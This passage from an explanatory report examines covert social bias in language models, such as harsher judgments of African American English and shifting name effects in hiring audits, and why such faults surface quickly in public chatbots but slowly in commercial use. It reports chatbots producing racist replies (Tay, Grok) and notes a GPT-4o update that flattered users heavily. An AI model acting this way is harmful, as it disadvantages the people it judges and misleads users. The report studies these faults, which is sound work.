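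Single features of African American English, such as "finna" ("about to"), were enough to bring out the stereotypes, and the effect was stronger for tweets with more of these features. To check whether the models were marking down any unusual English, the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text containing random errors. Neither explained the pattern.

### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the tweets' writers with occupations. The average score over 84 occupations was −0.046, so the models gave a job about 4.5% less probability on average after a tweet in African American English. The differences between jobs matter more than this small average. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links with the dialect, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian had some of the strongest. The link with the dialect accounted for about 19%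 of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text written by the defendant. When the researchers asked for a verdict on an unspecified crime, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The difference in convictions appeared in every model tested. The difference in sentencing appeared in every model except T5, and the researchers traced that exception to a single version, T5 base.

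Courts don't sentence people based on a tweet, so these figures don't predict how often a real system would harm someone. They do show that the associations can affect a model's decisions as well as the adjectives it chooses. A more realistic example would be a recruitment tool that reads applicants' social media posts.

### Before and after human feedback

To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was trained without it. People had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When dialect was the only clue, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could easily explain. (The *Nature* version prints −0.22 without its minus sign, but the preprint gives the negative value,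 and only that value fits the test statistic printed beside it.)

According to the abstract, human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. That is correct, but the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved. The covert stereotypes became slightly stronger, again by no more than chance would explain. With only nine prompts for each model, the test could have missed a modest change in either direction. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

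Human feedback can't be the only source of the favourable answers, because T5 was trained without it. The researchers also credit the filtering of training data. T5 was trained on C4, whose word filter could have removed some of the most openly racist text. They explain both results by saying that developers recognise open racism and work to remove it, whereas common sets of feedback examples contain nothing that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

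Larger models didn't solve the problem either. They processed African American English better and showed less prejudice when asked about African Americans, but more prejudice when given only text in the dialect. Poor comprehension of the dialect therefore doesn't seem to be the cause.

### Models that pass the usual tests

The same split appears with other groups. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When asked questions such as which of two people hadn't worked hard enough, with no evidence about either, it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

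The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues had adapted for word vectors. They gave a chatbot a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

share of one word set given its stereotypical label + share of the other set given its stereotypical label − 1

A bias score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. If a model assigns three of seven wedding words to Julia and six of seven office words to Ben, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. In one example, GPT-4 had to label 16 words "black" or "white", and it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black". Across eight models, responses were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

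Biased labels don't in themselves deny anyone a job, so Bai and colleagues also tested the models on related decisions. They had each model invent two people and divide two tasks between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive post and the Black candidate for a secretarial one, and to choose Ben to lead a management workshop and Julia to lead one on weddings. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when the association score was one point higher. The decisions closely matched the word lists, as the researchers acknowledge, so the link may be weaker in ordinary use.

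GPT-4 was much less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes to 91% of questions about whether a female student should study science, and to all of those about whether she should study the humanities. When it had to assign science to one student and the humanities to another, and the two were a man and a woman, it usually assigned science to the man. The researchers suggest that human feedback may contribute to this, since raters train the model by choosing between two replies.

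*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a base model, which had no post-training, with its post-trained version. On ambiguous prompts, the base model linked "black" with negative words 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%, where random choice would give 50%. When the prompts included racial names, the post-trained model's rate fell to 38.5%, below chance. Post-training seems to have taught the model to be careful about race, but only when race was clearly the subject. The result on ambiguous prompts has another possible explanation, because "black" and "white" are also colours.

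### Do newer models do better?

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-labelling test on models from late 2024 and 2025. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias before, and ran each model with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

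| Company | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four models were clearly biased without reasoning. With reasoning, the bias scores for OpenAI and Anthropic fell by more than two-thirds, while the other two hardly changed. The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Anthropic comparison uses the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on and off.

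They then tried words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but usually appear near bad or good things. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't simply suppress learned word associations. More likely, the intermediate steps let the model detect that the task is about race or gender and apply what post-training taught it. If so, reasoning should help least where the group is hardest to detect, as with dialect. Apsel and Jones also warn that a lower score on this test may not mean fairer treatment elsewhere.

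The dialect result has held up in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. For each trait, the researchers divided the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences to get an effect size, where 0.5 counts as medium.

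When the models rated one tweet at a time, tweets in standard English got better marks on nearly every trait. The effect was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation" but below 0.2 for "determination". Some of this may be a judgement of style, because calling a tweet unsophisticated does not necessarily disparage its author. Lower marks for intelligence are harder to excuse, since the two versions of each tweet say the same thing.

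The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions together, and in DeepSeek-V3 the effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. A chatbot that ranks job applicants also compares people with each other, so tests that show a model one person at a time may underestimate the bias in a shortlist.

The results contradict Hofmann's in one respect. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not reduce their bias, and often increased it in side-by-side ratings. However, the label named a dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group. A model may have learned to describe the group favorably and still be biased against the way some of its members write.

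Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct this bias directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had given the standard English one. This narrowed the gap on about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to the slightly different task of rating tweets side by side, where the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight.

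### An audit that found the opposite

Hiring tests that use names have given different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as a hiring manager. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The names came from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names that economists had used in field experiments. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

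The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, though two of those results don't survive a correction for testing so many models. These are some of the figures:

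| Model | Release | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white-sounding names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black-sounding names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black-sounding names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None (0.14, within chance) |

Gender bias followed a similar course. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

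Gao and colleagues think that post-training first pushed the models past equality and that developers later brought them closer to it. The first change would be an *overcorrection*, in which a measure against one bias creates the opposite one. The formula for human feedback shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a model says yes to 50% of white applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants. To make the rates equal, training would have to raise the odds of a yes for Black applicants by about 8%. If it raised them by 20%, the model would say yes to 52.6% of Black applicants, and no individual answer would reveal the overcorrection.

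The audit is strong evidence about direction but weaker evidence about cause. Only one model dates from 2023, so the contrast between generations depends on it. Gao and colleagues had no access to the companies' training, so they couldn't test whether post-training was responsible. They also used a single prompt and switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, and either choice might have affected the result.

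An average gap also hides most of a name's effect, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one. Because the prompt and settings were fixed, the name probably decided the outcome in most of these cases. Even the most consistent of the later models gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs.

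A gap of zero can also mean that a model isn't evaluating applicants at all, since a screener that accepts everyone treats all groups alike. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Other audits that Webster reviews differ from Gao's on which groups the models favour. In one, models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of tests, and in another they favoured women but marked down Black men.

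### One model, two directions

The hiring audit is consistent with the dialect studies, and two models appear in both. Llama-3.1-8B had the audit's largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names but gave lower marks to tweets in African American English. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the names slightly and marked down the dialect. Because each model showed both results, a change between model generations can't explain the difference.

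The most obvious difference is how race is signaled. Economists have used lists of distinctively Black names for more than 20 years, and their results are widely known, so a model has had many chances to learn to treat such names carefully. Dialect is a less familiar cue. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that post-training may suppress a model's reactions to an explicit mention of a group but leave the group's way of speaking as a proxy for it. The fall to 38.5% in *Aligned but Blind* when racial names appeared is also consistent with this.

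The tasks also differed. Gao's applicants had full work histories, which gave the models better evidence than a name, while in the dialect tests the models had only a tweet. Seeing one applicant at a time probably reduced bias in the audit, but it can't explain the whole contrast, because Kondapally's models gave tweets in the dialect lower ratings even when they rated each one separately.

A better test would use the same models and résumés throughout, and vary both the applicant's name and the dialect of a short cover letter. It would also show applicants one at a time in one run and in pairs in another, to measure how much that changes the results. Until researchers do this, a model's favourable result with names is no evidence of how it treats dialect.

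### Praise that depends on the name

Many employers will have a chatbot summarise applications and leave the decision to a person. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries for *Bias in the Tails*. They built 1,073 résumés from the US Labor Department's descriptions of real jobs and paired each with eight names, covering men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. Every summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the post.

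On average, names changed the length of a summary by less than one word, and the positivity of its language by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts stayed largely the same. The differences were in the evaluative sentence, mostly in the small share of cases where its wording changed a lot. These differences were larger in the three open models than in GPT-4o-mini.

When the researchers had a language model make hiring decisions from the summaries, the changes in wording affected who got through, but no group consistently lost. The same résumé might do better under a Black name for one job and under a white name for the next. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability*. It isn't social bias in the sense used here, because it doesn't systematically disadvantage a group, but it is still unfair to the person whose name happened to lead to less enthusiastic wording.

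The wording would vary somewhat even with the same name, so the researchers ran each name twice with different random settings. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than changing the settings did. This doesn't show whether the difference was a reaction to race or to any new name. Finding out would require comparing two names from the same racial group.

Nearly all the summaries omitted the applicant's name, as the researchers had instructed. A recruiter who read one might therefore assume that the name had not influenced it.

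### English and Persian

Safety training can also work better in one language than in another. In March 2026, during a war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight prompts in English and Persian. It reported that, across 800 replies, all four chatbots rejected antisemitism less reliably in Persian (ADL, 2026).

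The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* gives examples from the study. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, the chatbots said in nearly every English reply that it does. In one Persian reply, a chatbot said only that the boundary between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in Iranian official media "is sometimes blurred". The chatbots were also asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a derogatory term in Persian. They rarely mentioned antisemitism in their Persian replies, and Gemini answered with a general remark about how analysts study relations between states.

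This result is what one would expect if raters and safety examples were mostly English. A model can apply what it learned about an English slur to the Persian equivalent only if it treats the two as similar, so it would learn little about a Persian insult with no common English counterpart. ADL's findings fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the chatbots may also have used different sources in each language. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones, so it may have searched the web for the English replies and relied on its training for the Persian ones. Repeating the test with web search turned off would show how much of the gap remained.

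ADL also decided what counted as a good reply, and some prompts mixed antisemitic tropes with disputed questions about the war. People with different politics might grade some replies differently. This objection applies less to the "Jewlike" prompt, because the word itself is an insult and the chatbots did not challenge it.

As with Ozerov's questions about China, someone who asks in only one language cannot see the difference.

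### What safety training removes, hides and reverses

Safety training removes much of the open hostility. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own side and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

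In the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, training changed the models' answers to direct questions about a group but left their reactions to its dialect largely unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues say the training hides a prejudice, which suggests that a model has one underlying attitude and has learned to conceal it. This is less certain, because the answers and the reactions may be two separate habits, only one of which anybody tried to change. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites further research in which open bias fell as models grew while indirect bias rose, which also fits either explanation.

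Safety training hides a warning sign. A developer who saw GPT-3 describe African Americans as lazy had good reason to check how it would treat them as job applicants. GPT-3.5 described them as brilliant, so developers had no such reason to check it, even though its responses to African American English were about as negative as GPT-3's.

The reversals in the hiring audit create a different risk, because correcting one measured bias can make another worse. A firm that tested Llama-3.1-8B only with names would conclude that it favoured Black applicants. If it then adjusted the scores to compensate, a Black applicant who wrote in African American English could be penalised by the correction as well as for the dialect.

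## Why defects in public replies surface quickly

Developers who test a chatbot only with direct questions about ethnic groups can miss much of its bias, so users often have to find the rest. How long that takes depends on how many people see the replies and what they do next.

### From a bad reply to a repair

A chatbot's operator can act on an offending reply only after someone has seen it, recognised that something is wrong, recorded it and passed the record on. If a user recognises a slur but closes the window without recording it, nobody else will learn of it.

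Defects are easier to notice and report in a public feed. Strangers can see the reply along with the person who asked for it, and any of them can take a screenshot or link to the post. Because these readers know different things, one may recognize a fault that others miss. When Grok wrote "every damn time" about a Jewish surname in 2025, many readers may not have known the phrase, but only one had to recognize it to alert others. In a one-to-one chat, only the user sees the reply and must notice and report the fault alone.

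### The arithmetic of detection

Let *p* be the share of replies that offend, *s* the chance that someone sees, recognises and reports an offending reply, and *n* the number of replies. Any one reply leads to a report with probability ps. If the replies are independent of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If one in 1,000 of the 96,000 tweets that Tay posted in 16 hours was offensive, that would be 96 offensive tweets. The values here are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* or *s* for Tay.

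| Chance that someone reports an offending reply (s) | Average number of replies until the first report | Average wait at Tay's pace | Chance of a report within 96,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 99.99% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 17 hours | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 7 days | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 69 days | 1% |

The size of the audience affects *s*. If each reader independently has a chance *a* of reporting an offending reply, and *k* people read it, then

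s = 1 − (1 − a)^k

If each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting bias in a reply, the chance that at least one will do so is 0.1% with one reader and about 9.5% with 100. The chance rises even though the individual readers are no more alert or public-spirited. If a single reply gives no sign of the bias, however, even a million people reading it won't detect the bias.

The formula treats each reply as an independent draw with the same *p* and *s*. This isn't true of real conversations, where offending replies tend to cluster. Someone who gets ten in one conversation and dismisses the first will probably dismiss the rest, so those ten replies offer fewer than ten independent chances of detection.

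Users who provoke a chatbot raise the chance that a reply is defective (*p*), and they may also be more likely to publish a defective reply (*s*). Suppose 5% of replies go to such users, with a *p* of 1% and an *s* of 50%, while the other 95% have a *p* of 0.1% and an *s* of 1%. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *s* gives an estimate of one published defect per 20,000 replies. The correct rate is one per 3,900, because the users who get defective replies most often are also the most likely to publish them.

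The formula stops being useful after the first report. One screenshot can lead people to run thousands of tests on the question that produced the bad reply, as happened in August 2026 when people began typing other nationalities into Google. These tests raise *n*, *p* and *s* together.

### Measurements from BlenderBot 3

Meta has published figures that allow a rough estimate of *p* and *s* for a real chatbot. On 5 August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the web, on a public website open to adults in the United States. By 8 August, according to Fortune (2022), the reporter Jeff Horwitz had posted a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to say that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich".

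Users of the chatbot BlenderBot 3 could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and explain why they disliked it. Meta AI's announcement *BlenderBot 3* (2022), updated after the first weekend, reports 70,000 conversations in which users flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. Only a quarter of participants gave any feedback.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers 2.76 million replies made up to 17 November. Users flagged 0.10% of them as inappropriate. Paid raters also judged a sample, three to each reply, and found 1.1% inappropriate by majority vote. The raters considered 46% of the flagged replies good. If the raters were right, users flagged only about 5% of the inappropriate replies.

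That would still reveal a fault quickly. With a *p* of 1.1% and an *s* of 5%, Meta would receive one justified flag for every 1,800 replies on average, or about one every two hours at the rate people were using the site. These flags went privately to Meta, so they don't show how often users published a bad reply. "Inappropriate" also covers general rudeness, so the share of replies with social bias must have been smaller.

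In the same data, people who provoked the chatbot don't seem to have reported its replies much more often than other users did. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic filter marked more than 5% of its messages as unacceptable, and about a quarter of conversations met this threshold. Raters found 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in these conversations, compared with 0.59% in the others. Provocation therefore seems to have quadrupled *p*, although the filter may have created part of the difference by sorting the worst conversations into one group. Users flagged 0.104% of replies in the adversarial conversations and 0.099% in the others. Someone who has worked to get an offensive reply has little reason to complain to the company about it. They may have posted it elsewhere, but the data don't cover that.

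Meta's safety filter scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four public test sets, but only 51 on messages from the website. The score combines how many offensive messages the filter catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually offensive. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the filter had already blocked the replies it recognised as offensive, so the only offensive replies left in the data were ones it had missed. After the researchers retrained it with labelled messages from the site, its score there rose to 98.

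### Users as auditors

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines how people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. It covers 15 cases, involving products such as search engines, translation programs and a credit card. None involved a chatbot, but in the best-known case a crowd found a bias that the company's tests had missed.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. An algorithm cropped the preview to show only Madland. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Other users then made tall images with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the algorithm preferred McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, a user swapped the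 ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.

Within days, these users had publicly improvised a paired test and ruled out a rival explanation. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. The company apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the algorithm.

Very few of the people involved did much work. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) examined 17,984 tweets about four such cases. Of these, 11,323 were about the cropping, where activity peaked three days after Madland's post. In every case, the vast majority of participants tweeted only once, and many of these tweets just repeated the news or expressed anger. The researchers think such tweets mattered as much as the experiments, because they pressured companies and regulators to respond.

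The three days measure how fast the news spread after somebody noticed the bias, not how long it took for somebody to notice. In January 2019 another Twitter user had pointed out that the same algorithm cropped two women's heads out of a news picture but kept two men's. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing changed. The algorithm had therefore been cropping pictures in public for at least 20 months before its racial bias became widely known. Shen and colleagues note that the people who raised the two issues had similar numbers of followers. They suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made users more alert to racism by September 2020, but they leave the question open. Madland was also already thinking about the subject, because he had been tweeting about the video service Zoom failing to recognise his colleague's face.

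Experts miss such faults for two main reasons, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). They may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm or fail to foresee how people will use the product. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning program. After launch, the team learned from users that the program called mosques and synagogues "churches".

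Shen and colleagues also distinguish instance-based audits, in which one output proves the fault, from comparison-based audits, which need several outputs. This is close to the distinction between overt and covert bias. When Google Photos labelled a photo of Black people "gorillas", nobody needed to check how it labelled white people. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement about arrest records beside a search for her own name, she had to search for many other names to find out whether race made a difference.

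Ordinary users can make such comparisons if they have a suitable tool, but most chatbots don't offer one. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students at an American university a tool that showed Stable Diffusion's images for two prompts side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports the students submitted, 74% involved a comparison. The study had no group without the tool, so it can't show how many of these faults the students would have found anyway.

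### How long detection took

The table below lists the cases described so far. The time of the first offending reply is rarely known, so "time to detection" runs from the chatbot's launch, or from the update that caused the fault, to the first known report. The actual time between the first offending reply and the report may be much shorter.

| Chatbot and fault | Setting | Users or replies | Time to detection | Who noticed | Time to withdrawal |
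|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016: racist and sexist tweets | Public feed | Over 96,000 tweets | Under 1 day | Users and journalists | About 16 hours |
| BabyQ and XiaoBing, 2017: political replies | Group chats | Unknown | At most 5 months | Users | At most 5 months |
| Zo, 2017: remark about the Quran | One-to-one chat | Unknown | At most 7 months | A reporter | Not withdrawn over this |
| Zo, 2018: unequal blocking of religions | One-to-one chat | Unknown | At most 19 months | A journalist | Not withdrawn over this |
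| Lee Luda, 2021: insults to minorities | One-to-one chat | Over 750,000 users | At most 17 days | Users | 19 days |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022: stereotype about Jews | One-to-one chat | 70,000 conversations in the first days | At most 3 days | A reporter | Not withdrawn over this |
| Grok, July 2025: praise of Hitler | Public feed | Unknown | At most 13 hours | Users and xAI | 16 hours after the update |
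| Google's AI Overviews, 2026: warnings about ethnic groups | Search page | Over 2 billion users | Unknown | A Reddit user | Not withdrawn; uneven repairs |

Faults in Tay and Grok, the two chatbots that posted to a public feed, surfaced within a day, while faults in one-to-one chats took anywhere from a few days to many months. This fits the arithmetic, but there are only two public cases, and hostile users were goading both chatbots. The number of users also varied greatly. According to a *Wired* article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, Zo was open only by invitation at first, so fewer people could have come across its faults. Zo's unequal treatment of religions, a covert bias, took the longest of any fault in the table to surface.

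### The cases that are missing

This table, like any list of incidents, can't include faults that nobody has detected. The AI Incident Database accepts most entries only if someone has already reported the incident elsewhere. Its page on Tay links to 28 articles. If a chatbot gave one group slightly worse advice for three years and nobody noticed, it would have no entry because nobody would have written about it.

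Lists of known incidents make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out faults that haven't surfaced yet. Suppose 100 chatbots each have a hidden fault. Fifty of the faults take an average of one week to surface, and the other 50 take an average of 20 years. After two years, a list of incidents would contain nearly all of the quick cases and about five of the slow ones. A reader would conclude that more than 90% of faults surface quickly, although only half do.

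Comparing public and commercial chatbots by counting known incidents has the same weakness. The database would contain few commercial faults if they were rare, but also if they were common and hard to notice. To find out which is true, researchers would have to test a random sample of both kinds of chatbot, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

### What crowds overlook

People post what surprises or angers them, and social bias makes up a small part of what they report about chatbots. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort problems that Reddit users had reported with seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. About 4.5% of the problems concerned fairness, a category that included complaints about students cheating with AI. On average across the chatbots, 61% of reports were about wrong or unreliable answers. The researchers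 suggest that users mostly report problems that are obvious in daily use, and that unfairness may be harder to see. The low figure therefore doesn't show that these chatbots were rarely biased.

Crowds also tend to look for faults where others have looked. Of the labels that Deng's students used for the groups affected, 37% concerned race and 32% gender. Students who had viewed more of the researchers' worked examples found faults at a higher rate, but many of their reports were variations on those examples. No report combined disability with education, for example.

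A gradual change can go unnoticed even when thousands of people are describing it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot, or about using it for therapy, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers' statistical method would have raised an alert by October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour became a matter of public debate only in April 2025, after OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it. The posts were public throughout, but the trend was not visible in any single post. A slow shift in how a chatbot treats one group would be at least as hard to spot as this rise in emotional dependence.

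### False alarms and early harm

Publicity is weak evidence that an accusation against a chatbot is true. Screenshots are easy to fake, and a genuine one can leave out the user's message telling the chatbot what to say. Outsiders can sometimes check the claim by asking the chatbot the same question, as Reuters tried to do with BabyQ.

Accusations based on comparisons are harder to check. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, told similar stories. New York's financial regulator investigated and, about a year and a half later, found no illegal discrimination against women. Critics called its audit inadequate. The stories alone could not show whether the card discriminated, since couples with equal limits had no reason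 to tweet.

Shen and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between evidence and publicity at two review sites. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The accusation drew wide publicity, but a court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Users of Booking.com showed that the site's formula never gave a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10, but few people heard about it. The business owners had more to lose, and Yelp had a forum where they could organise.

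Even a well-founded public complaint may achieve little. In May 2020 users began to point out that Portrait AI, an app that turned photos into old-fashioned paintings, made people of colour look white. The developer added an apology to the app's description, blamed training data that consisted mostly of portraits of Europeans, and promised to fix the problem soon. Li, Kingsley and colleagues found it still unresolved when they wrote their 2023 study.

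Public detection also requires people to see the offending replies. If each one has a chance *s* of leading to a report, the chatbot will produce 1/*s* of them on average before the first report arrives, however rare such replies are. That is ten if *s* is 10% and 1,000 if *s* is 0.1%. A larger audience raises *s*, so the first report comes after fewer offending replies, but more people see each one.

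Meta openly accepted this drawback. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, wrote after the first weekend that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demonstrations were important for building better systems. Xu and colleagues used the public conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. By then, based on the raters' figures, users had received about 30,000 inappropriate replies. Those users had at least accepted terms warning that the chatbot might be offensive, unlike people who came across Tay's tweets.

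## Why defects in commercial use go unnoticed

Anyone in the United States could try BlenderBot 3, repeat a question that had given someone else a bad answer, and post the result. But a bank's customers can seldom see or repeat one another's conversations with its chatbot. Unequal treatment by the chatbot is especially hard to find because the affected customers, the bank and its suppliers each lack some of the information needed to detect it.

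### One applicant, one reply

A screening chatbot might pass 25% of applicants from one group on to a recruiter, but only 23% of equally qualified applicants from another. Suppose a woman in the second group receives a polite rejection. She had a 77% chance of being rejected, and would have had a 75% chance if the chatbot treated both groups alike, so the rejection is very weak evidence of discrimination. If she initially put the probability of discrimination at 50%, one rejection should raise it only to 50.7%, and 20 independent rejections by the same chatbot only to 63%.

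Customers do catch errors they can check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. The passenger needed only his own conversation and the airline's rules to find the error, but a rejected applicant needs other people's results to detect bias.

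*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports and searching them for groups that suffer harm unusually often. Its method found such groups in vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions, using comparatively few reports. But people report only what they notice, such as a fever after a vaccination, and a job applicant never sees the lukewarm summary that a chatbot wrote for the recruiter.

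### How many cases a small gap takes

The employer is better placed than the applicant because it has everyone's results. Even so, it needs a lot of them to tell a small gap from chance. If the two groups' success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z_a depends on how often the employer will accept a false alarm when there is no gap (the *significance level*). The usual limit is 5%, which gives 1.96. The value of z_b depends on how often the test should detect a real gap (the *power*). For 80%, z_b is 0.84.

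With rates of 25% and 23%, the squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.1771 = 0.3646, and the squared gap is 0.0004, so each group needs about 7,150 people.

| Success rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 15% | 250 |
| 25% and 20% | 1,090 |
| 25% and 23% | 7,150 |
| 25% and 24% | 29,030 |

Real groups are rarely the same size. If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants, the employer needs about 38,800 applications in total to detect the two-point gap. At 100 a week that would take seven and a half years, and the employer would probably have replaced the chatbot long before then.

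The employer must also know which groups to compare. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and found that teams often struggled to anticipate which groups and kinds of unfairness to consider. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. An employer that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about one, even if its chatbot is perfectly fair. A standard correction for this raises the required sample from 7,150 people per group to about 13,600.

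A paired test needs far fewer cases. If 5% of pairs get different answers, about 980 pairs are enough to detect the two-point gap. But someone has to decide to run one, and ordinary business records don't contain such pairs.

### Missing group data and private logs

A business cannot make any of these comparisons of real applicants unless it knows who belongs to which group. A help desk has no obvious reason to ask about a customer's religion or ethnicity, and many customers would object if it did.

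An analysis by the hiring software company Eightfold shows what a firm with this information can see. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings in which the candidates had stated their race or gender. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés, had several models score each candidate's fit for the job, and calculated the share of each group that scored well. The *impact ratio* is the lowest group's share divided by the highest group's. Under the "four-fifths rule" of American employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

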